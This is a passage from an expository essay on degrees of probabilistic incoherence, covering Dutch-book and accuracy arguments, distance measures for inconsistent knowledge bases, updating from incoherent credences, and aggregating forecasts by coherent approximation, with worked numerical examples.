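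One half of the proof is short. With stakes S₁, …, Sₙ, the gambler's profit on bet i is Sᵢ(qᵢ − Iᵢ), the agent's gain with the sign reversed. Take any coherent x. If the possible cases had the probabilities that generate x, the gambler's expected profit would be

S₁(q₁ − x₁) + … + Sₙ(qₙ − xₙ)

A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit under any coherent probabilities x. Each term in that expected profit is at most |Sᵢ| times |qᵢ − xᵢ|. So if the absolute stakes sum to 1, the expected profit is at most the largest of the |qᵢ − xᵢ|, and if each absolute stake is at most 1, it is at most their sum. These bounds hold for every coherent x, including the one nearest to q, so the gambler can't guarantee a profit greater than the distance from q to that nearest x.

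The other half, that some set of bets reaches this limit, follows from the theory of linear programming. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a quantity subject to constraints, where the quantity and the constraints are all linear, meaning that they contain no squares or products of the unknowns. Finding the largest-change distance is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of the possible cases and a number ε. The aim is to make ε as small as possible while keeping the probabilities coherent and changing no credence by more than ε.

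Every linear program has a dual. The dual of a minimization is a maximization, with one unknown for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each unknown. In the dual of the distance problem, the limit on how far credence i can move becomes the stake on proposition i, and the probability of each case becomes a requirement that the gambler's profit in that case be at least a certain amount. The dual problem is therefore to choose stakes that maximize this guaranteed profit. By the duality theorem, if both problems have a best solution, their best values are equal.

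Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove the same equality by treating the bets as a game. The gambler picks stakes that sum to 1, and an opponent picks a coherent x to minimize the gambler's expected profit. If the opponent goes first, the gambler puts the whole stake on the credence with the largest gap |qᵢ − xᵢ|, for an expected profit equal to that gap. The opponent therefore picks the x that minimizes the largest gap, which is the nearest coherent point. By the minimax theorem, the order of play makes no difference in a game of this kind, so the gambler can guarantee the same profit when going first, as a real gambler must.

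The stakes also have a geometric meaning. If we enlarge a small square centred on (0.6, 0.6), it first touches the line of coherent credences, x + y = 1, at (0.5, 0.5), when each side is 0.1 from the centre. The line then separates the square from the points where the credences sum to less than 1. The gambler should use equal stakes because x and y have equal coefficients in the line's equation. With 50 cents on each proposition, the agent pays 60 cents and collects 50, a loss of 0.1 on stakes that sum to 1. With $1 on each, the loss is 0.2, which equals the total change in credences needed to reach (0.5, 0.5). When a set of bets and a coherent point give the same number, no other bets are better and no other coherent point is closer.

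In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to 0.0334 less than the third. A gambler who buys a bet on each part and sells one on the whole, with a stake of one third each, earns 0.0111 whatever happens. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent.

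De Bona and Finger prove the two equalities in a more general setting that includes conditional probabilities and intervals, and credit Robert Nau with similar results in a 1981 report. They also had to correct one of the betting measures. Staffel originally allowed only a full unit stake or none on each proposition, but such bets can't guarantee a loss for some incoherent agents. For example, suppose an agent gives probability 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B, 0.3 to both being true and 0.2 to exactly one being true. The first two should add up to twice the third plus the fourth, but they add up to 0.6 rather than 0.8. To exploit this, a gambler must stake twice as much on "both" as on each of the other propositions. If fractional stakes are allowed, the gambler can earn a sure 0.1 by staking 1 on "both" and one half on each of the others. The sum-of-changes distance is also 0.1, because the agent can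 become coherent by lowering "both" to 0.2.

The escrow rates correspond to relative changes. If the limit applies to the agent's total escrow, the program allows each credence to fall by a fraction ε of itself, or to rise by a fraction ε of its distance from 1. The agent with 0.6 and 0.6 needs to lower each by one sixth, which matches its escrow/sum rate of 1/6. For the gambler's escrow, the relevant credences are those the agent would have to give to the denials of the two propositions. These are 0.4 each and must rise by a quarter to reach 0.5, which matches the rate of 1/4. An agent that is certain of a proposition and its negation leaves 0 for each denial, so the gambler's rate is infinite because no percentage increase can raise 0.

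Distance can also measure how incoherent it is to be certain of contradictory claims. Suppose an author is certain of each of 1,000 claims in a book, and also certain that the book contains a mistake. Any 1,000 of these 1,001 beliefs could be true together, but all 1,001 could not. The author would become coherent by lowering every credence by 1/1,001, so the largest-change distance is tiny. For someone who is certain of a single claim and its negation, that distance is 1/2. The sum of changes is 1 in both cases. De Bona and Finger show that the largest-change version matches a measure that Knight proposed for classical logic in 2002.

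### Knowledge bases and the independence postulate

Computer scientists arrived at the same distances while working on a different problem. A probabilistic knowledge base is a set of statements, such as "the probability of A given B is 0.7", for use in an expert system. Potyka and Thimm point out in *Consolidation of Probabilistic Knowledge Bases by Inconsistency Minimization* that building one usually requires combining the views of several experts, and that small disagreements can mean no probability function satisfies all the statements. The standard methods of inference then fail, even if most of the statements are fine.

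David Muiño used distance to measure the inconsistency of the knowledge base of CADIAG-2, a medical expert system, and found that the inconsistency was infinitesimal. Matthias Thimm instead started from postulates, adapted from work on classical logic, that a measure of inconsistency should satisfy. Three of these postulates, called consistency, continuity and independence, are the demands that De Bona and Finger proved incompatible. Independence means that a statement doesn't affect the score if it belongs to no minimal conflict.

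Thimm argued that a family of distance measures satisfies all three properties, but the rain-and-wind example rules this out. The example gives probability 0.5 + ε to rain with wind, 0.5 to rain without wind and 0.8 to rain. The only minimal conflict is between the first two statements. The distance measures violate independence because adding the third statement increases the distance even though it is not part of that conflict. If distance is the largest change to any one probability, the first two statements are ε/2 from coherence, and adding the third raises this to (0.2 + ε)/3.

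De Bona and Finger attribute the problem to an assumption about how inconsistency is repaired. In classical logic one restores consistency by deleting statements, and a statement that belongs to no minimal conflict never needs deleting. With probabilities, one can make a smaller change by widening "0.8" to "between 0.8 and 1". Deletion is the extreme case, where the interval becomes 0 to 1. If ε is 0.1, one possible repair is to widen the three statements to 0.55–0.6, 0.45–0.5 and 0.8–1. None of these intervals could be narrower with the others fixed, yet this repair changes all three statements, including the supposedly harmless 0.8.

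They therefore call a statement innocuous if it is compatible with every repair of this kind, and require only that removing an innocuous statement leave the measure unchanged. A statement that wind has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 would be innocuous here, because every repair allows wind a probability in that range. Thimm had already considered a weaker rule, which covers only statements that share no basic propositions with the rest. De Bona and Finger's version covers more statements, but they expect innocuous statements to be very hard to identify in a large knowledge base.

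All the usual distances satisfy the revised postulates, so we need other properties to choose between them. With the sum of changes, the scores of two groups of statements add up whenever the groups have no conflict in common, in the same wider sense of conflict. The largest change lacks this property but always stays between 0 and 1. For example, if an agent gives probability 0.9 to a tautology and 0.1 to a contradiction, each error scores 0.1. Together they score 0.2 by the sum of changes and 0.1 by the largest change. The sum is better for measuring how much work a repair will take.

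### Conditional probabilities

So far the coherent set has been convex, meaning that the straight line between any two coherent points stays inside it. Conditional probabilities can make it non-convex. Suppose one doctor puts the probability of fever given a rare infection at 0.7, another puts it at 0.9, and a third says that 1% of patients have the infection. Thimm and Potyka count a statement about what happens given the infection as true if the infection has probability zero, so the three numbers are coherent if the first two agree or the third is zero. If we plot the three numbers as a point in a room, with the third as the height, the coherent points form the floor and a wall standing on it. A straight line from a point on the floor away from the wall to a point partway up the wall leaves the coherent set in between.

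If the doctors compromise on the probability of fever, the changes sum to 0.2. The nearest coherent point is only 0.01 away, but it requires that nobody has the infection, which is a silly way to settle the disagreement. The computation is harder because a search that keeps making small improvements can stop at 0.2 and miss the smaller value.

The algebra shows where the difficulty comes from. "The probability of A given B is 0.7" means that P(A and B) = 0.7 × P(B). If we allow an error ε in the 0.7, the equation contains ε × P(B), a product of two unknowns, and the problem is no longer linear. Nico Potyka's solution was to put the error outside the product:

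P(A and B) − 0.7 × P(B) = ε

The minimal violation measure is the smallest total size of these errors that any probability function can achieve. If size means the sum of the errors or the largest error, computing the measure is again a linear program, though it can have a huge number of unknowns, one for each possible case. When no statement is conditional, the errors are changes in probability, and minimal violation gives the same result as distance. Potyka and Thimm note that minimizing the sum may leave one statement with a large error, while measures that penalize large errors more heavily tend to spread the error across statements.

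The doctors' minimal violation, measured by the sum of errors, is 0.002, which is the 0.2 disagreement multiplied by the 1% chance of infection. A gambler can guarantee that the doctors lose the same amount in dollars. A bet on fever given infection is called off if the patient isn't infected. The gambler can sell the doctors such a bet for 90 cents and buy one for 70, earning 20 cents if the patient is infected and nothing otherwise. To make the profit certain, the gambler also sells them a bet that pays 20 cents if the patient is infected, at a price of 0.2 cents. The gambler then earns 0.2 cents, or $0.002, in either case.

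De Bona and Finger argue that minimal violation has a clear meaning in terms of bets, though they accept that some critics may have been fair to dismiss the ordinary distances between conditional probabilities as mere geometry. The betting interpretation is also the measure's main limitation, because the doctors' disagreement hardly matters to a gambler betting on a random patient but matters a great deal to someone treating an infected patient. If we remove the third doctor's statement, the measure falls to zero, because the infection might then have probability zero. Under Bruno de Finetti's alternative approach, which treats conditional probabilities as basic, the disagreement would still be incoherent, but checking coherence then requires a sequence of linear programs.

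Some experts are also more reliable than others. De Bona and Finger, following Nau, let each statement have its own confidence factor, which determines how heavily changes to its probability count towards the distance. In betting terms, the factor is the largest stake the gambler can place on that statement. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, another gives no rain 0.6, and we trust the first twice as much. The distance by the sum of changes is still 0.2, but the only nearest point is now 0.6 and 0.4, so only the less reliable forecaster's probability changes.

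### Finding the statements responsible

A knowledge engineer can't tell from a single number which statements to check. In *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, Thimm therefore divides the measure among the statements using the Shapley value from game theory. Each statement's share is the average amount by which adding it raises the measure, taken over every order in which the statements can be added. In the rain-and-wind example with ε = 0.1, the sum-of-changes distance is 0.3, of which the 0.6 and the 0.5 each receive about 0.117 and the 0.8 receives about 0.067. The 0.8 therefore contributes to the incoherence, although it belongs to no minimal conflict.

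Flaminio and colleagues have a different procedure for the largest-change distance. Suppose a knowledge base contains two probabilities for A (0.3 and 0.4), two for B (0.6 and 0.8) and one for C (0.7), where the three propositions are unrelated. The distance to coherence is 0.1, because of the disagreement about B. Widening every statement by 0.1 would restore consistency, but it would also make the statement about C less precise unnecessarily.

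Their procedure instead finds the smallest groups of statements that are as inconsistent as the whole knowledge base, and widens only those. Here it first widens the two statements about B until they agree on 0.7. It then measures the inconsistency of the remaining statements, which is 0.05, and widens the two about A until they agree on 0.35. No conflict remains, so the statement about C stays at exactly 0.7.

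## Whether it is better to be less incoherent

A measure of incoherence is of little use without an argument that lower values are better. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, summarize a strategy for giving one, which they developed over several papers:

1. Coherent credences have two advantages. No other credences are more accurate in every possible case, and no gambler can make a Dutch book against them. Incoherent credences lack both advantages.
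2. Accuracy and protection from sure loss both come in degrees.
3. From any incoherent credences, some move towards coherence improves accuracy and reduces the sure loss, whatever turns out to be true.
4. An agent that makes such a move is therefore better off, even if it never becomes coherent.

Most of the mathematics goes into showing that a move of this kind always exists.

### The guaranteed gain in accuracy

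De Finetti proved the basic result for the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between an agent's credences and the truth values. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he wanted a test of coherence that didn't involve an opponent, because an agent that expects to bet might set its prices according to what it thinks the opponent believes.

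The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a Brier score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lower scores are better, and the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, score 0.50 in either case. By adopting them, the agent would be certain to lower its score by 0.02, which is also its squared distance from coherence.

A triangle shows why these two numbers match. Its corners are the agent's credences q, the nearest coherent point x* and the truth-value point w. The angle at x* is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving slightly from x* towards w would give a coherent point closer to q. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from q to w is then at least the sum of the squared distances from q to x* and from x* to w. The Brier score is the squared distance to w, so replacing q with x* lowers it by at least the squared distance to coherence.

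The same argument works for the other Bregman divergences. From the definition of d, we get

d(w, q) − d(w, x*) − d(x*, q) = Σ [φ′(xᵢ*) − φ′(qᵢ)](wᵢ − xᵢ*)

The right-hand side is the rate at which d(x, q) starts to change as x moves from x* straight towards w. Every point on that line is coherent, since the coherent set is convex, and x* already has the smallest divergence of any coherent point. The rate therefore can't be negative, which gives the Pythagorean inequality:

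d(w, q) − d(w, x*) ≥ d(x*, q)

If a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, d(w, q) is the penalty for q in case w. The left-hand side is then the accuracy gained by moving to x*, and the right-hand side is the distance to coherence.

The gain in accuracy is sometimes larger than the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.8 in rain with wind, although the second can't be more probable than the first. The nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.7, at a squared distance of 0.02. Adopting them reduces the agent's squared error by 0.02 if it rains with wind or doesn't rain, but by 0.22 if it rains without wind.

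The scoring rule has to be continuous. Schervish and colleagues give an example of a discontinuous strictly proper rule under which no coherent forecast does at least as well as a particular incoherent one in every case.

### Moving part of the way

An agent that can't become fully coherent can gain by moving straight towards x* if the penalty is a convex function of each credence, as the Brier score is. Moving a fraction λ of the way then gains at least λ times the distance to coherence. If the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 goes halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, its score falls to 0.505 in either case, and this drop is three quarters of what it would gain by becoming fully coherent.

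The same move reduces the loss that a gambler can guarantee. When each stake is at most $1, that loss equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent point, measured by the sum of changes. Let y be that nearest point, and suppose the agent moves a fraction λ of the way towards some coherent point x. The point a fraction λ of the way from y to x is also coherent, and its distance from the agent's new credences is 1 − λ times the old distance. So moving straight towards any coherent point reduces the loss, and moving towards x* also improves accuracy. In the example, the guaranteed loss falls from 20 cents to 10.

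### What the result leaves out

This result compares an agent's credences only with points on the path to a nearest coherent point, so it doesn't imply that the less incoherent of two agents is more accurate. An agent with credence 0.2 in rain and 0.9 in no rain has a squared distance to coherence of 0.005, compared with 0.02 for an agent with credence 0.6 in each. If it rains, however, the less incoherent agent has a total squared error of 1.45, and the other has 0.52.

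*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* treats preferences for accuracy and coherence as compatible but not equivalent. When a measure of inaccuracy conflicts with a measure of incoherence, it suggests using the conflict as evidence against one of them. For example, suppose we measured inaccuracy by adding up the absolute gaps between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). If exactly one of three horses will win, credences of 1/3 in each would always have a penalty of 4/3, while credences of 0 in each would have a penalty of 1. It seems better to reject this measure than to conclude that the agent should be certain that no horse will win.

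Repairing one credence at a time can also make matters worse. In an example from De Bona and Staffel, put here in terms of the weather, an agent has these credences:

| Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|
| Rain with wind | 0.4 |
| Rain without wind | 0.4 |
| Rain | 0.9 |
| No rain | 0.2 |
| Wind, given rain | 0.5 |

With stakes of at most $1, a gambler can guarantee a profit of 10 cents from the agent. The agent notices that its last credence, in wind given rain, violates the ratio formula, which says it should equal the credence in rain with wind divided by the credence in rain. The agent therefore changes it to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.444, and the guaranteed loss rises to 14.4 cents. The mistake was the 0.9 credence in rain, since the other unconditional credences all fit a 0.8 probability of rain. Applying the formula to the mistaken 0.9 made a credence wrong that had been fine before.

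### Incoherence as accuracy forgone

The distance to coherence, d(x*, q), is the largest gain in accuracy that an agent with credences q can guarantee by changing them, so it has a meaning even for agents that aren't on the same path. Under the probabilities that generate x*, d(x*, q) is how much higher the expected penalty is for q than for x*. No other credences have a lower expected penalty than x*, because the scoring rule is strictly proper. A guaranteed gain can't exceed the expected gain, so no alternative can guarantee more than d(x*, q). By the Pythagorean inequality, x* guarantees at least that much.

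The distance to coherence is therefore the largest gain in accuracy that the agent could have had for certain, whether or not the penalty is convex. By the Brier score, that gain is 0.32 for Bob and 0.00005 for Ann.

We can conclude that less incoherent agents are always better in some respect only if we also assume that forgoing a larger sure gain is a worse fault. Suppose one employee ignores a form that would get him a free $900, and another ignores a form worth $10. The first has made the bigger mistake, even if he ends the year richer. By the same standard, the agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.9 has made a smaller mistake than the agent with 0.6 and 0.6, whatever the weather turns out to be. This seems right as a judgment about avoidable error, but it's a poor guide to whose forecast to trust.

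### Sure loss and good decisions

Konek accepts the general strategy but thinks Staffel chose the wrong practical value. Credences are useful when acting on them turns out well, and the size of the sure loss is a bad measure of this. Conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be perfectly coherent, but the forecasters' credences are much better guides to action.

Suppose Joshua, who has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails but knows that the chance of heads is 0.2, must choose between two options:

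| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value, given the known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $3 | $4 | $3.80 |
| Risky | −$1 | $6 | $4.60 |

The risky option is better if the chance of heads is below 1/3. Joshua takes the risky option if he decides by his credence in heads, and the safe one if he decides by his credence in tails. Moving his credences towards 0.5 and 0.5 steadily reduces his guaranteed loss, but once his credence in heads passes 1/3, he takes the worse option whichever credence he uses. Raising only his credence in tails, towards 0.8, eventually leads him to take the better option whichever credence he uses.

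The accuracy argument has a similar limitation. If Joshua moves his credences halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, his Brier score is certain to fall from 0.68 to 0.545. If he moves them halfway to 0.2 and 0.8, his score would be 0.89 after heads and 0.29 after tails, an average of 0.41 at the known chances. A guaranteed gain is the best one can aim for without evidence about which credence is wrong, but Joshua has such evidence.

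Konek proposes to measure how well credences guide action by the utility that an agent loses through bad choices, averaged over the decisions it might face. Every choice between two options that depends on a single proposition has a threshold t, the credence at which the agent would switch. With suitable scaling, a wrong choice costs 1 − t if the proposition is true and t if it is false. An agent with credence x chooses wrongly at every threshold above x if the proposition is true, and at every threshold below x if it is false. Its average losses are

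- if true: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t)m(t) dt
- if false: ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt

where m(t) is the weight given to decisions with threshold t. These two losses form a strictly proper scoring rule. If m(t) is 2 everywhere, they are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. If m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), the logarithmic score. Konek thinks the weights should reflect how likely the agent is to face each decision. If they reflected how much the agent cared about each decision, relying on the average would be wishful thinking.

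The earlier results also hold if we judge credences by how well they guide decisions instead of by how accurate they are. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are certain to lead to better decisions on average, and the distance to coherence is the utility that the agent is certain to forgo. An agent that doesn't bet with gamblers therefore has a practical reason to be less incoherent.

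However, an agent may now use one scoring rule to measure accuracy and another to measure guidance, and a move that improves one score may not improve the other. Konek gives the example of an agent with credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. He shows that no small move straight towards a coherent pair of credences is certain to improve both the logarithmic score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. He therefore assumes that the agent's two rules are sufficiently similar. He gives an exact condition for this, which the Brier score meets when paired with either the logarithmic or the spherical score, but admits that he has no proper defence of the assumption. His proof also covers only a proposition and its negation, and his measure ignores choices among more than two options.

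Staffel replied to her critics in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek* (2022), but she had already written in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that her theory evaluates credences and isn't meant to tell particular people how to change them, as Konek acknowledges. This answers the objection that the nearest coherent credences are the wrong ones for Joshua to adopt. It doesn't make the size of a sure loss a good measure of practical value, and Konek's scoring rules are better for that purpose.

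### Whether luck can change the ranking

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that a judgment about rationality shouldn't depend on luck. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain on a November day in Seattle doesn't become irrational if the day turns out dry. He therefore proposes a principle of comparative consistency. If one agent is less incoherent than another, and both respond to new evidence in the same way, the first should not become the more incoherent of the two, whatever the evidence.

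In his counterexample, two agents consider a coin whose chance t of landing tails could be anything from 0 to 1. Each has a curve showing how their credence is spread over t, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be 1. The area under Carl's curve, 1/(1 − t), is infinite, while the area under Dora's, 1/√(t(1 − t)), is π, so Dora is less incoherent.

They toss the coin once and multiply their curves by the chance of the observed result, which is 1 − t for heads. If it lands heads, Carl's curve becomes flat at 1, so he is perfectly coherent, while Dora's area falls to π/2. If it lands tails, Carl's area stays infinite and Dora's is again π/2. The toss therefore determines which of them is more coherent afterwards.

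The agents skip the step of Bayes' rule that divides by the overall probability of the observed result. Without this step, even a coherent agent becomes incoherent. For example, one who starts with a flat curve at 1 would have an area of only 1/2 after either result. Babic omits the division deliberately, because it would bring any finite area to 1 and leave no incoherence to compare. He concludes that it may matter only whether the area is finite, so that the division is possible, and not how incoherent an agent is. He also argues against banning curves like Carl's, since statisticians often start from credences with an infinite total.

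The example shows that degrees of incoherence fit badly with this way of updating, but the updating rule is the less plausible of the two. Comparative consistency is also doubtful, because if an agent is confused only about what will happen if it snows, a day without snow makes the confusion harmless, and it seems reasonable for the ranking to change. Babic directs the objection only at the accuracy argument and finds the argument from sure loss compelling.

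### Learning from an incoherent starting point

The argument from sure loss also counts against leaving out the division when updating credences. Suppose a coherent agent has credence 0.4 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind and 0.2 in no rain. Under conditionalization, the standard rule, the agent should raise its credence in wind to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 on learning that it is raining. In an example from De Bona and Staffel, the agent plans to use the undivided 0.4 instead. A gambler who knows the plan sells the agent a $1 bet on rain with wind for 40 cents, and a bet that pays 40 cents if it doesn't rain for 8 cents. If it rains, the gambler buys a $1 bet on wind from the agent for 40 cents, which cancels the first bet. The agent loses 8 cents whether or not it rains.

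Conditionalization assumes coherent credences, so it gives no guidance to an incoherent agent. A gambler can guarantee that such an agent loses money whatever its updating plan, so De Bona and Staffel ask how much the plan adds to this sure loss. If an agent plans to have credence 0.5 in wind after learning of rain, they treat that credence as its price for a bet on wind that is called off if it doesn't rain. They then calculate the largest guaranteed loss with and without the plan, with stakes of at most $1. An agent satisfies tolerant conditionalization if its plans don't increase that loss.

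For example, Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind, 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. Each has a guaranteed loss of 10 cents. If it rains, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in wind and 0.5 in no wind, while Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both would then be coherent about the wind, but Jane's planned credence in wind adds nothing to her guaranteed loss, while Clara's adds 13 cents to hers.

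Jane's plan works because it conditionalizes coherent credences that are as close as possible to hers, measured by the sum of the changes. Those credences are 0.45 in each kind of rain, 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. Other coherent credences are equally close, so she could have planned any credence in wind from 4/9 to 5/9. An agent can always plan this way, and for a coherent agent it amounts to ordinary conditionalization. An agent with no new evidence would move to one of the nearest sets of coherent credences.

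If the rule uses a Bregman divergence instead of the sum of changes, the agent's plans match those of a coherent agent whose credences and plans together are more accurate in every case. The two versions of the rule can recommend different plans, but Jane's plan satisfies both if we apply the squared distance to her credences in the two kinds of rain and no rain.

De Bona and Staffel don't regard tolerant conditionalization as a requirement. It suits an agent that doesn't know where its incoherence comes from. If Jane discovers that she misread a forecast when she set her credence in rain with wind at 0.4, she should correct it, even if her new plan would have added to the sure loss from her old credences.

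## Repairing incoherent probabilities, and what the repair costs to compute

An agent that doesn't know where its incoherence comes from can replace all its credences with the nearest coherent ones. Osherson and Vardi proposed using this repair to combine the forecasts of a whole panel, and called the idea the coherent approximation principle. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, write it as an optimization problem. Pool the judges' forecasts into one list q₁, …, qₘ, in which the same event may appear several times, and find the coherent x₁, …, xₘ that minimize

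(x₁ − q₁)² + … + (xₘ − qₘ)²

With a single judge, this is the projection by squared distance. If all the judges are coherent and forecast the same events, the result is the plain average of their forecasts.

### A projection by hand

Suppose a judge gives probability 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.9 to "A or B". The third number can't exceed the sum of the first two, which is 0.8, so the repair must remove an excess of 0.1. Lowering only the 0.9 would make the sum of squared changes 0.1² = 0.01. Splitting the change equally among the three numbers makes that sum a third as large, because squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. The projection therefore raises A and B by 1/30 each and lowers "A or B" by 1/30, which gives about 0.533, 0.333 and 0.867. These numbers satisfy the other rules of probability too, so the repair is finished.

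The repaired credences imply a probability of 0.533 for A alone, 0.333 for B alone, 0.133 for neither and zero for both, although the judge never said that A and B exclude each other. The zero arises because a projection stops at the edge of the coherent set, where some case often has probability zero. The repair can't make the judge's Brier score worse, whichever case occurs, but I would ask the judge for the probability of both events rather than estimate it from the repaired credences.

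### Combining a panel

The usual way to combine forecasts is to average them. As *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out, averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Suppose three judges consider p, q and "p and q", and each skips one of them:

| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
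| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

Each judge's probabilities are coherent, but averaging them makes "p and q" more probable than q. The coherent approximation principle changes both of these probabilities to 0.15 and leaves the probability of p unchanged.

For squared distance, minimizing over the whole list gives the same result as averaging the forecasts for each event and then projecting the averages, with each event weighted by the number of judges who forecast it. Another procedure is to repair each judge's forecasts first and then average them. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, distinguishes these procedures, which can give different results. Suppose a second judge gives A, B and "A or B" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, which are coherent. Averaging these with the first judge's 0.5, 0.3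 and 0.9 gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, which need no repair. Repairing the first judge's forecasts before averaging gives 0.517, 0.417 and 0.783 instead.

### How much accuracy the repair adds

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five panels. Rice University students forecast stocks and economic indicators, basketball enthusiasts forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners forecast local house prices and pollution. Each person judged 34 events, of which 10 were simple and 24 were compounds such as "p and not q". The table gives the average Brier score per forecast, where lower is better:

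| Panel | Original forecasts | Each judge repaired | Plain average | Panel combined and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (47 judges) | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy (31) | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball 1 (29) | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball 2 (36) | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Homeowners (17) | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each judge separately lowered the score by 9% to 19%. The theorem on projections already guaranteed some improvement, so the experiment could only measure its size. Averaging alone did better than repair alone on every panel except stocks. Adding repair to averaging lowered the score by a further 3% to 14%. That gain was largest for stocks, where the questions drew on 30 simple events instead of 10. Fewer judges would have answered any one question, which probably made averaging less effective.

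A person who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. The original stock and housing forecasts scored worse. Making each judge's forecasts coherent separately removed an avoidable error but did not make the judges well informed, and both sets of forecasts still scored above 0.25.

Predd and colleagues also measured the slope, which is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Repairing each judge's forecasts separately increased the slope on all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks. Because no theorem guarantees that a repair increases the slope, this is better evidence than the Brier scores that the repair recovers something the judges knew. However, the combined forecasts had a lower slope than the individually repaired ones on four of the five panels.

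### Giving coherent judges more weight

The size of the repair may also indicate which judges to trust, so coherence weighting gives more influence to judges whose answers need less repair. Suppose one judge gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning and a 0.3 chance of losing, while another gives 0.6 and 0.8. The repair lowers the second judge's probability of a win from 0.6 to 0.4. Weighting the judges equally then gives an average of 0.55, while counting the first judge three times as much gives 0.625.

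The optimization can also include weights directly, by multiplying each squared change by the weight of that credence. If the 0.9 for "A or B" had twice the weight of the other two credences, it would move half as far as they do, and the repaired credences would be 0.54, 0.34 and 0.88.

The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 judges on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) tested two ways of weighting judges by credibility. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted one and took about as long to run. Both the weighted and unweighted versions used coherent approximation, so the difference in accuracy comes from the weighting.

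Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, use the method when the decision maker wants a probability for just one event. Each forecaster answers several related questions, and the incoherence of the answers helps set that forecaster's weight. The extra questions are meant to show who reasons carefully. Mandel and colleagues have since applied coherence-based repairs to intelligence analysts' judgments.

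Unlike projection, weighting judges by their coherence comes with no guarantee. It works only if coherent judges tend to know more about the subject. Some evidence supports this, since the top 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament also did better than others on tests of logical coherence. But someone who knows nothing and gives 0.5 to every event and its negation is perfectly coherent about those pairs, and would get more weight than an expert who says 0.93 and 0.10.

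Coherence is also uninformative when the questions are logically unrelated, because any answers to them are coherent. If a panel assigns questions at random, some judges will receive fewer related ones and look better for that reason alone. A judge who is asked about both an event and its complement, and who gets the second probability by subtracting the first from 1, will look coherent without having thought about the event twice. Weighting by coherence is most useful when all the judges answer the same related questions and can't easily see how the questions are connected.

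### How the choice of distance changes the repair

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, compare repairs by two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with language models as well as human experts in mind. One version is the divergence d(x, q) from the coherent credences x to the original credences q. The other swaps x and q. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the credences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. The repairs, with the squared distance added for comparison, are:

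| Quantity minimized | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Kullback–Leibler, swapped | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |

The unswapped version divides the odds of all three events by the same number, about 13. This has little effect on the 0.99, whose odds are 99 to 1, but reduces the 0.6 to 0.11. The unswapped version therefore favours whoever gave the most extreme forecast. When three judges give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the same event, it gives 0.27, while the swapped version gives their average, 0.30.

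The right choice depends on where the credences came from and how they will be used. The unswapped version suits a forecaster who will be judged by the logarithmic score, since its repair is certain to improve that score. The squared distance does the same for the Brier score. The squared distance would be a bad choice under the logarithmic score here, because the penalty is infinite if an event assigned probability 0 happens.

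Hess and Levine justify the swapped version differently, by supposing that each expert has watched a separate series of trials and reports how often an event occurred. The coherent probabilities most likely to have produced these reports then minimize the swapped divergence, with each expert weighted by the number of trials that expert watched. Predd and colleagues argue similarly for squared distance, assuming that each forecast is a coherent probability plus random noise of the same size.

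These differences shrink when the credences are nearly coherent. For the judge whose credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the unswapped Kullback–Leibler repair gives 0.544, 0.339 and 0.883, each within 0.02 of the projection.

### Repairing conditional probabilities

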